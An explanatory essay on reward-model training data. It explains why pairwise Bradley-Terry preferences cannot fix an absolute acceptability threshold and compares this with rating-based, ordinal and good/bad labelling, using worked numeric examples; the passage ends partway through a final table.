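# Absolute acceptability judgments and pairwise preferences in reward data

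## How comparisons become reward scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to a response to a given prompt. Developers of language models use these scores to steer what their models write. Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences, in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A pairwise preference ranks the two responses but doesn't measure how good either one is.

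The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

### From two responses to a score

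In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the method at OpenAI to produce short summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, a 20-year-old man writes that he is nervous about his first ever date, which is tomorrow, with someone he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle to the beach, but the weather is too poor for swimming, and he asks for tips. Summary a mentions the first date, the cycling and the nerves. Summary b mentions only a date at the beach with a girl he met recently, and asks what to bring.

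In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. They then compared two summaries on a 9-point scale that ran from confidence in one to confidence in the other. The loss that trained the reward model used only which summary the annotator preferred, not how confident they were.

The reward model starts as a language model that the researchers had already trained to write summaries. They added a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. This layer begins with random weights, so the first scores are meaningless. Training must bring the scores into line with the annotators' choices, which requires a rule relating the two.

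The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(a) for the score of response a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a scores one point more than b, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses a is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or 73%. Scores of 1 and 0 give that figure, and so do scores of 101 and 100, because only the gap enters the formula.

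Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded choices. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training procedure averages it over the whole dataset. The table gives the values for a few gaps, with natural logarithms.

| Gap r(a) − r(b) | Predicted chance of choosing a | Loss if the annotator chose a | Loss if the annotator chose b |
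|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice. If the chosen response was already ahead by one point, the push is 0.27. If it was behind by one point, the push is 0.73.

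Disagreement among annotators keeps the gap between two responses' scores from growing without limit. If 73 of every 100 annotators choose response a, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, because widening the gap further adds more loss from the 27 dissenters than it removes from the other 73. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair, so the size of a gap has to come from patterns across many similar pairs. Lambert reports that developers usually train for only one pass over the data, to keep the reward model from memorizing individual choices.

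### What the scores are for

The simpler use is best-of-N. A developer draws N responses to one prompt, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with N from 8 to 512 and described it as a mild form of optimization that doesn't require training the language model.

Policy training changes the language model. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give to each prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the probabilities toward responses that score well. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm of this type, with the reward

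R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty that grows when the policy makes a response much more likely than the starting model did, and β sets its weight. The penalty's average is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

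The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates the annotators' preferences, and it is least reliable on text unlike the text they judged. To see how much this matters, the same researchers trained a series of policies against an early reward model, each with a different β, and asked annotators to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, annotators preferred the summaries much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Within the safe range, annotators preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times that size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

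### From handwriting specimens to language models

In 1927, long before language models, the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a way to turn choices into distances in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or a child's drawing. He started from the fact that the same observer, shown the same two specimens on different days, will sometimes reverse the verdict. Reversals become rarer as the difference in quality grows, so the proportion of verdicts for each specimen can be used to measure the distance between them.

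Thurstone allowed only two answers, such as "better" and "worse", and excluded "equal". In the simplest version of his law, the observer's impressions of each specimen vary independently and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The distance between two specimens is then √2 times x, where x is the standard normal value corresponding to the proportion of comparisons the first specimen wins. If it wins 73% of the time, x is 0.61 and the distance is 0.87 standard deviations. To turn distances into scores, the investigator sets one specimen's value to zero. Thurstone thought any specimen would do, "since the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary".

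In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one. The Elo rating system in chess is closely related, and uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the Bradley-Terry model to large neural networks. Annotators watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip. With 900 such choices, made in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips. They also adjusted the formula to assume that one answer in ten was random. Under Bradley-Terry, a wrong choice becomes almost impossible when one clip's reward is much higher than the other's, but people make mistakes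 at a fairly steady rate even when the answer is obvious.

Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Their annotators picked the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The predicted chance of picking response i is then e^(r(i)) divided by the sum of the same exponential over all four responses. With two options, this formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach GPT-2 a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The later summarization project went back to pairs, and pairs became the norm. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents pairwise comparison under Bradley-Terry as the common way to model preference data for language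 models.

### Why ask for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues said they collected comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. They also trained reward models on labels from a program that knew the true reward and supplied either comparisons or exact reward totals. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because no human took part, this test shows how easily a network learns from each kind of label but not how consistently people label.

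Ziegler and colleagues also found in early experiments that human annotators struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were "almost as useful" as absolute numbers. Stiennon and colleagues cited recent work on evaluating dialogue systems to support the same choice of comparisons.

These are sensible reasons about effort, noise and ease of learning, but they don't imply that a comparison contains everything a grade does. The "almost" in the GPT-2 project's conclusion suggests that it doesn't.

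In an absolute judgment, an annotator rates one response by itself. Lambert gives a typical scale from 5 (excellent) to 1 (incorrect or unhelpful), where 3 means acceptable but nothing special and 2 means partly correct but confusing or incomplete. A line between 2 and 3 therefore separates the responses the annotator would accept from those she would not. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer collect cruder absolute judgments. According to Lambert, models are commonly trained on rankings, while ratings are often used as metadata.

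A win rate of 61% against human-written summaries is hard to interpret without knowing how good those summaries were, and some were poor. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarization models on comparisons, but to judge quality directly, they also had annotators rate summaries on a 7-point scale, where 1 meant terrible and 4 meant okay but with plenty of room for improvement. Summaries from their larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, received the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries.

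### Two responses that the annotator would reject

In the earlier example of the man with the date at the beach, suppose the language model had produced two different summaries. Summary c says he takes his girlfriend of three years for a swim, and summary d says his girlfriend leaves him at a festival. Both are false, so an annotator who rated them one at a time would give each a low mark for accuracy and would not want anyone to read either.

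But on her form she can record only which summary is better. She picks c, since it at least gets the beach right. The dataset gains the record "c preferred to d", which has the same form as the earlier record "a preferred to b", even though she would have been content to publish both a and b. The loss for each record is the same function of the gap between the two scores, and training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. Neither the record nor the loss reflects her opinion that c and d should both be thrown away.

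Such a comparison is still worth having. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often just the better of the responses shown, and that a model can learn from well-labeled pairs even when every response in them is wrong. Summary c is a smaller mistake than d, and a good reward model should score it higher. But the annotator also thought both summaries were bad, and the form only had room for the preference.

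Giving annotators more answer options does not necessarily show whether they find either item acceptable. Christiano and colleagues let annotators declare two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. A tie entered the training data as half a vote for each clip, which favors equal scores whether both clips were superb or both were useless. Pairs that annotators could not compare were left out of the data. Finer scales have the same limitation. In early work that Lambert describes, the AI company Anthropic used an 8-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, then reduced the answers to a binary choice for training. Even with all eight points kept, the scale would measure how much better one response is than the other, and an annotator can be quite certain of that while wanting neither.

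Suppose a developer runs best-of-N with N = 2 and draws c and d. A reward model that has learned perfectly from the comparisons gives c the higher score. The procedure therefore returns c, a summary with the wrong woman in it and a swim that the post had ruled out.

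## Why comparisons leave the zero point undetermined

A developer could try to stop best-of-N from returning the false summary c by having it return nothing when the highest score is below zero. This works only if a score of zero means something like "just acceptable". Training on comparisons can't give zero that meaning, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores.

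### The constant that cancels

Take any reward model r and add the same constant k to every score it gives, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + k. For two responses a and b to prompt x, the new gap is

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = [r(x, a) + k] − [r(x, b) + k] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

The constant k cancels, so every predicted probability stays the same, as does the loss for every comparison, whichever response the annotator chose. More annotators, or more careful ones, would give better estimates of the gaps but would not help determine k.

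Thurstone dealt with this by setting one specimen's value to zero. If k were the only unknown, a developer could similarly find one response that is just acceptable and subtract its score from all the others. But Thurstone could compare any specimen with any other, while in reward data the two responses nearly always answer the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt. Both responses to prompt x receive the same c(x), which cancels just as k did.

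Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. A dataset with 10,000 prompts, and comparisons only within each prompt, leaves 10,000 constants free. A response known to be just acceptable fixes the constant only for its own prompt. If all prompts shared one unknown constant, a developer could still sort the responses to all the prompts from best to worst and see where the language model does badly. Because c(x) can vary by prompt, the comparisons don't determine that order.

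### Two prompts with the same votes

Suppose responses have a true quality score, where zero means just acceptable. Prompt A has two acceptable responses, with scores of 3 and 2. Prompt B has two unacceptable responses, with scores of −4 and −5. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the better response to A wins with probability σ(3 − 2) = σ(1), or about 73%. The better response to B wins with the same probability, because σ(−4 + 5) is also σ(1).

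The table gives four reward models that fit these votes equally well. Each has an average loss of 0.58, the lowest that any reward model can reach on such votes.

| Reward model | Scores for A | Scores for B | Average loss | Responses above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3, 2 | −4, −5 | 0.58 | Both responses to A |
| 10 subtracted from every score | −7, −8 | −14, −15 | 0.58 | None |
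| Each prompt centered on zero | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.58 | The better response to each |
| 7 subtracted for A, 7 added for B | −4, −5 | 3, 2 | 0.58 | Both responses to B |

With a threshold at zero, the last model accepts the two responses it should reject and rejects the two it should accept. Yet all four models give the same result in best-of-N, since each puts the same response first for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) make the same distinction in *Poolwise*. A shift c(x) doesn't affect which response a developer picks for a single prompt, but it can change which responses she keeps when she filters a dataset that covers many prompts. It can also change which responses pass a floor, because a floor applies one standard to the responses to every prompt.

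### Comparing answers to different prompts

An annotator could also compare a response to A with a response to B. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that nothing in the theory limits comparisons to a single prompt. The worse response to A has quality 2 and the better response to B has quality −4. The true gap is 6, so annotators should choose the response to A 99.8% of the time. The centered model in the table predicts 27% and the last model predicts 0.03%, so a handful of votes would rule out both.

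Cross-prompt comparisons can't rule out the second model, because subtracting 10 from every score leaves the gap between A and B at 6. If a chain of comparisons connects all the prompts, it fixes their constants relative to one another, which reduces 10,000 unknowns to one. The developer then knows that the responses to A are better than those to B, but not whether any of the four is good enough.

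Estimating the distance between prompts takes care when the responses compared are far apart in reward. At a gap of 6, only about one choice in 400 goes to the weaker response, so a few dozen unanimous votes can't distinguish a gap of 6 from one of 8. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound that grows as preferences approach certainty, and they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

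*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also tested cross-prompt comparisons, using six language models and 40,000 comparisons per run. One condition paired responses to the same prompt, and the other paired randomly chosen responses, usually to different prompts. The random pairs produced better reward models, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. The reason given in the full version of the paper is that responses to different prompts are expected to differ more in quality, and wide gaps are easier to label correctly.

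This is good evidence about ranking but weak evidence about levels. An existing reward model served as the annotator, so every response had a score that the program could compare with any other. A human annotator would first have to decide what makes a recipe better than a proof. The researchers also evaluated the trained reward models by best-of-500, which compares only responses to the same prompt, so a wrong c(x) would not have affected the results.

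### Where a trained model's level comes from

A trained reward model outputs definite numbers, so something must determine c(x). The pairwise loss raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by equal amounts, so it has no direct effect on their sum. The clearest case is a final layer that adds one adjustable number, called a bias, to every score. The bias cancels in every comparison, so the loss never changes it. It keeps its initial value unless the developer uses weight decay, a routine penalty that shrinks a network's parameters toward zero. Neither the initial value nor the penalty depends on what annotators find acceptable.

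The rest of the network can move the level indirectly, because different responses share features. If annotators often prefer responses with numbered steps, training raises the scores of such responses in general. When both responses to a prompt have numbered steps, both scores will then rise, even if no annotator ever judged either one good.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran into the free constant when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. They wanted to use, for example, the median or the lowest of the models' scores for a response, as protection against the errors of any one model. But if each model has its own c(x), the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest offset for that prompt, whatever the response is like. Their remedy was to add a small penalty to the loss,

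η [r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]²,

which pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. In the example, it would select the centered model from the table. That makes the models' scores comparable with each other, which was the purpose. But zero now means the midpoint between the two responses that the annotator happened to see, and for prompt B that midpoint has a true quality of −4.5. Eisenstein and colleagues add that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxicity or factuality labels, need no such adjustment.

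A reward model that starts with a meaningful scale can lose it when trained further on comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia began with a model that predicted helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They trained it further on comparisons and then extrapolated the resulting change in its weights. The final model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected. The researchers concluded that a score from such a model can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

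That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the levels are not pure noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied six reward models, three of them trained on pairs, using two Nvidia datasets of human-rated responses, HelpSteer and its successor HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer, human ratings differ noticeably between prompts. They kept the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts, first using the raw scores and then after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses. The subtraction removes much of the level but preserves every ranking within a prompt. For the three pair-trained models, it lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-4 scale.

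So the raw levels held some useful information about quality, plausibly because answers to different prompts share features. If answers that ignore the question usually lose, the network learns to score them low, even when both answers to a prompt ignore the question. The comparisons don't guarantee this, though, and the levels look much less informative on HelpSteer2. There, 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores lay between prompts, while the human ratings showed essentially no variation between prompts.

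The score levels also didn't provide a stable threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose cutoffs that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their HelpSteer sample. For five of the six models, the same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of the other half and 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. The responses in HelpSteer2 may be better, which would explain part of the increase, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

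### What the form does with a double rejection

Annotators often have an opinion about how good the answers are in absolute terms, and some rating forms let them record it. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and can vote for either one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of them and "both are bad" 17.0%.

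Chen and colleagues model the "both are bad" vote as

max(q(a), q(b)) < t,

where q is the quality that the voter perceives and t is the voter's threshold. Add 7 to both qualities and the answer may change, although the gap doesn't. The votes illustrate the difference. Among pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points between January and August 2024, which the researchers attribute mainly to voters becoming harder to please. Over the same months, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Anyone who had only those votes would have missed the change.

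Many forms have no button for rejecting both responses. If the annotator must choose, she picks the less bad one, as with summaries c and d, and the form records her rejection of both as an ordinary preference. If the form allows ties, she may mark two useless answers as tied. A tie means that the responses are equal, which is a different claim from both being useless and may well be false.

The usual statistical models of ties make this explicit. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, train reward models with an extension of Bradley-Terry that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Write d for the gap r(a) − r(b). Their formula for the chance of a tie then simplifies to

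P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / [1 + θ² + θ(e^d + e^(−d))],

where θ is at least 1 and sets how readily annotators declare ties. With θ = 2, the chance is 33% at a gap of 0, 27% at a gap of 1 and 7% at a gap of 3. It is 33% for two responses that both score 3 and for two that both score −5, because only the gap appears in the formula.

The half-vote method that Christiano and colleagues used for ties has the same limitation. Earlier work on ranking the models in Chatbot Arena also used it, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). If the annotator uses a tie to reject both responses to prompt B, training pulls their scores together. The data no longer record the true difference between −4 and −5, and they still don't record how bad both responses are.

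Knowing how strongly an annotator prefers one response doesn't determine the zero point either. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that response. Under Bradley-Terry, 75% corresponds to a score gap of 1.1, wherever on the scale the two responses lie. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, infer strength from signals such as how quickly an annotator answers, and rank comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. They note that even such rankings can identify the scores only up to a linear transformation, which can move the zero point, just as 0° is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

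The annotator instructions in *HelpSteer2-Preference* define three strengths of preference: "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Annotators should choose "better" when both responses are correct and follow the instructions but one is clearer, and also when one response is misleading and the other is wrong. Both cases are recorded the same way, though a user could rely on either response in the first case and on neither in the second.

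An annotator can also skip a pair, or a developer can discard it later. If an annotator skips a pair because both responses are hopeless, the data look the same as if the prompt had been confusing. Developers also discard pairs for other reasons. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest. Discarding a pair removes both the comparison and any evidence of how good the responses were in absolute terms.

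### "Neither response is valid"

*HelpSteer2-Preference* let annotators reject both responses by choosing "Neither response is valid", coded −100. Otherwise, the three to five people who judged each pair chose from six preferences, coded from −3 for "Response 1 is much better" to 3 for "Response 2 is much better". Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to make annotators look harder for small differences.

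Annotators were to reject both responses only for "egregious issues", when neither followed the instructions or gave a correct answer. If both had faults but did what the prompt asked without a critical error, annotators were to state a preference. In the guidelines' example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response says 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the right answer is 5 a.m. the next day, or 4 a.m. during daylight saving time. Choosing the better response would be pointless, and a user who trusted either could miss a phone call by hours.

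The number −100 only marks that an annotator judged both responses invalid. If the researchers had averaged it with the other codes, it would have counted as an enormous preference for Response 1. They excluded these answers from the preference data instead. This was reasonable for Bradley-Terry training, since the loss requires a winner and a loser, and an annotator who rejects both responses chooses neither. But the reward model trained on the comparisons never received the only label on the form that described absolute acceptability. If two of five annotators called both responses invalid and the other three preferred Response 2, those three preferences could still enter training as an ordinary comparison, without the two rejections.

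How often annotators rejected both responses is unclear. Wang and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the items had fewer than three usable labels, but this figure also counts items that annotators skipped because they couldn't rate them well. It leaves out items where one or two annotators rejected both responses and at least three others stated a preference. The researchers dropped a further 22% of items because the preferences averaged out to about zero, which reflects disagreement over which response was better and doesn't show whether either was valid.

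In this dataset, at least, annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness, from 0 to 4, before comparing the two. Low ratings for both Singapore answers would preserve the rejection that is missing from the comparison data.

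## Rating each response by itself

If two Singapore answers are each rated 0, a reward model can learn from those ratings without converting them into a preference. Absolute judgments usually take the form of a rating on a scale, a set of ratings for separate attributes, or a label such as "good" or "bad". Each form scores a response without reference to another response's score. The meaning of the scale depends on the labeling instructions.

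### Predicting the number

The simplest method trains the reward model to predict the rating. If an annotator gives response y to prompt x the rating s, the loss is

loss = [r(x, y) − s]².

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models at Nvidia to predict each response's rating, with squared error as the loss. If a response is rated 0 and the model scores it 0.2, the loss is 0.04. Adding 7 to the score raises the loss to about 52. In a Bradley-Terry model, a constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt cancels, but here it changes the loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another, which Bradley-Terry scores can't establish. This conclusion holds to the extent that annotators apply the scale in the same way to every prompt.

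Their ratings still involved some comparison, though, because annotators rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other. This was meant to ensure that a much better response got a much higher rating. It probably makes the gap between the two ratings better reflect the difference in quality, but it may also raise the rating of a mediocre response shown beside a terrible one.

Training a reward model on ratings does not seem to harm its ability to rank responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on preferences for the same responses. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while Bradley-Terry models trained from scratch scored between 91.5 and 92.7. Ratings lose some detail, because a five-point scale is coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred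 one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Squared error is less suited to setting a threshold, because the average rating minimizes the loss. Suppose half the annotators give one response a 4 and half give it a 0, while all of them give another response a 2. If ratings of 0 and 1 mean "unacceptable", half the annotators would reject the first response and none would reject the second, but the model should learn a score of 2 for both.

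The loss also treats the steps on the scale as equal, so it penalizes mistaking a 0 for a 1 as much as mistaking a 3 for a 4. *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* points out that the distances between ordered categories are unknown. It cites Liddell and Kruschke's argument that treating ratings as ordinary numbers can reverse the difference between two groups.

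### Cut-points on a hidden scale

Ordinal regression uses only the order of the categories. It assumes that each response has a position on a hidden continuous scale and that cut-points divide this scale into the categories on the form. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the standard formula. If t_k is the cut-point above category k, then

P(rating is k or lower) = σ(t_k − r).

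The chance of each category is the difference between two neighboring values of this formula. Suppose the categories are "useless", "poor", "fair" and "good", with cut-points at −2, 0 and 2.

| Score r | Useless | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 46% | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | 12% | 38% | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 73% | 95% |

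The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's category. For a response with a score of 1, the loss is 0.77 if the annotator rates it "fair" and 1.51 if she rates it "poor".

The cut-point between "poor" and "fair" can serve as a threshold, because an annotator is more likely than not to call a response above it at least fair. That may be too weak a guarantee, since she would still call a response with a score of 1 poor or useless 27% of the time. A developer who wants a 95% chance that she calls a response at least fair must require a score of at least 2.94.

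Training estimates the cut-points together with the scores. Adding 10 to every score and every cut-point changes no probability, so the position of zero is a convention. *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan*, a survey analysis, fixes its lowest cut-point at zero. But the data determine how far each response lies from each cut-point, and that distance is enough to set a floor. Because all prompts share the same cut-points, adding a constant to one prompt's scores would change the predicted ratings and raise the loss.

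Afsharrad and colleagues apply cut-points to graded comparisons. These cut-points divide the gap between two scores into levels such as "slightly better", so they can't place a single response on a scale. Even when the researchers shifted every training label by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for clean labels. The cut-points had adjusted to the shift. If lenient annotators called poor responses fair, an ordinal model of single ratings could similarly learn a lower cut-point and still rank responses well, so a ranking benchmark would not reveal the change.

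### What a 3 means

A cut-point between "poor" and "fair" is useful because the words mean something, but one between 5 and 6 may not be. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI model to grade an answer from 1 to 10. The prompt lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth, but doesn't define any of the ten numbers. Even if a reward model learned to predict such grades perfectly, a developer wouldn't know whether a 5 was good enough to show a user.

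The HelpSteer2 guidelines define each score from 0 to 4. For correctness, a 3 allows a small amount of missing information but nothing misleading. A 2 allows misleading information and minor hallucinations (details the model made up). A developer who won't tolerate misleading answers therefore has good reason to put the threshold between 2 and 3.

The minimum acceptable rating is less obvious for helpfulness. A 3 means the response is mostly helpful, and a 2 means it is partly helpful but misses the user's overall goal in some way. Even a 1 is "still usable and helpful in a small way". On the 1-to-5 scale that Lambert describes, a 3 is acceptable but nothing special, while on Nvidia's scale it is the second-best rating. The Nvidia guidelines describe the levels without setting a minimum, so the developer has to choose one.

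### Ratings from what users say next

Most chatbot users never rate an answer, but their next message sometimes shows what they thought of it. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses such messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. A language model sorted each user's reaction into one of five categories: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers then searched the neutral cases for hidden positive reactions and dropped the rest, which left about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

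Their ordinal loss asks three yes-or-no questions about each response: is the label above 1, above 2, and above 3? The final score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

Label 2 is error correction and label 3 is positive engagement, so P(above 2) is the predicted chance of a favorable reaction. Two responses can have the same R but different values of P(above 2). For example, R is 2.7 whether P(above 1), P(above 2) and P(above 3) are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 or 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, but the chance of a favorable reaction is 70% in the first case and 50% in the second. A developer who wants a threshold would do better to use P(above 2) directly.

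Peng and colleagues want scores that let one threshold filter out unacceptable responses to any prompt. They tested this on 948 responses from held-out conversations by measuring how often a response with positive feedback scored above one with negative feedback, across all prompts. Their model clearly beat several reward models trained on pairs. Some of its lead may come from the researchers producing the test labels in much the same way as the training labels. The test also measures only the order of scores, so it shows how well a threshold could separate the two groups but not where to set it.

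These labels also may not measure acceptability. Only about 1% of follow-up messages in an initial sample contained explicit praise, so the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. But some users ask a follow-up question because the first answer was unclear, and others complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers found about 572 such complaints, roughly 0.3% of the dataset, and corrected their labels. These corrections largely determined whether their smaller model scored refusals as good or bad. Without them, its accuracy fell from 90% to 29% on test prompts where refusal was right, and rose from 72% to 97% on harmless prompts, where it should prefer a helpful answer.

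### Five attributes and one reward

HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has one output for each attribute and is trained on all five with squared error. A 3 means advanced vocabulary on the complexity scale and a moderately long answer on the verbosity scale, so a higher rating on either is not necessarily better.

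Ranking responses requires a single number, so Wang and colleagues merged three of the outputs:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

They chose these weights because they best separated the chosen from the rejected responses on RewardBench. For their evaluation on that benchmark, they also added 0.55 times complexity and subtracted 0.4 times verbosity. So although the ratings are absolute, comparisons determined how much of one attribute makes up for a lack of another.

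In an example from the guidelines, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One response lists moisturizers, mild soap and other sensible measures. Its ratings of 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence give a goodness of 6.15 out of a possible 7.6. The other response blames eczema on a tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance. Its ratings on the same three attributes are 1, 0 and 3, which give a goodness of 2.0, with 1.35 of that coming from its coherence rating.

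Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe, and the guidelines label the one about the tainted soul unsafe. This safety rating is the form's only pass/fail rating of a whole response, but the reward model's five outputs don't include it.

Training can move the zero point again. Before using goodness in PPO, the researchers subtracted the average for HelpSteer2 responses, which was about 5.9 judging by the dataset's mean ratings, and divided by the standard deviation. A reward of zero therefore meant that a response was as good as the dataset's average, which is well above any plausible minimum. Because they used the same two numbers for every prompt, a developer could still convert a threshold from one scale to the other.

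### When one impression colors every rating

Rating attributes separately helps set a minimum standard only if annotators can judge each attribute independently. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94, compared with 0.50 between coherence and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the responses were coherent, so their helpfulness depended most on factual accuracy. Alternatively, annotators may form an overall impression that influences every rating. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

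Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found direct evidence of such leakage. One group of annotators marked whether 900 texts, most of them written by language models, contained each of ten kinds of error. A different group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. The study included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make it less true, and the instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Judgments of repetition, refusal and formatting were unaffected, so the leakage seems to be worse for errors that take effort to check.

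Confident writing also misled annotators. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write more assertively or more cautiously, and checked 300 of the responses themselves. Annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. A threshold on such correctness ratings could reject a true response that reads badly and accept a false one that sounds authoritative.

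A single overall rating has the same problem. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating, and found that refusing to answer lowered it most and factual errors much less. Separate labels for factual errors are therefore still worth collecting, but raters need to check the facts more carefully than they can by glancing at a fluent paragraph.

### Good or bad

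With only two labels, the cut-point model reduces to ordinary logistic regression with a threshold at zero. The chance that an annotator calls a response good is σ(r), and the loss is

−log σ(r) for a good response, and −log σ(−r) for a bad one.

Prompt A had two acceptable responses and prompt B had two unacceptable ones. Four different reward models fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose annotators now label both responses to A good and both responses to B bad.

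| Reward model | Average loss on comparisons | Average loss on labels |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.58 | 0.05 |
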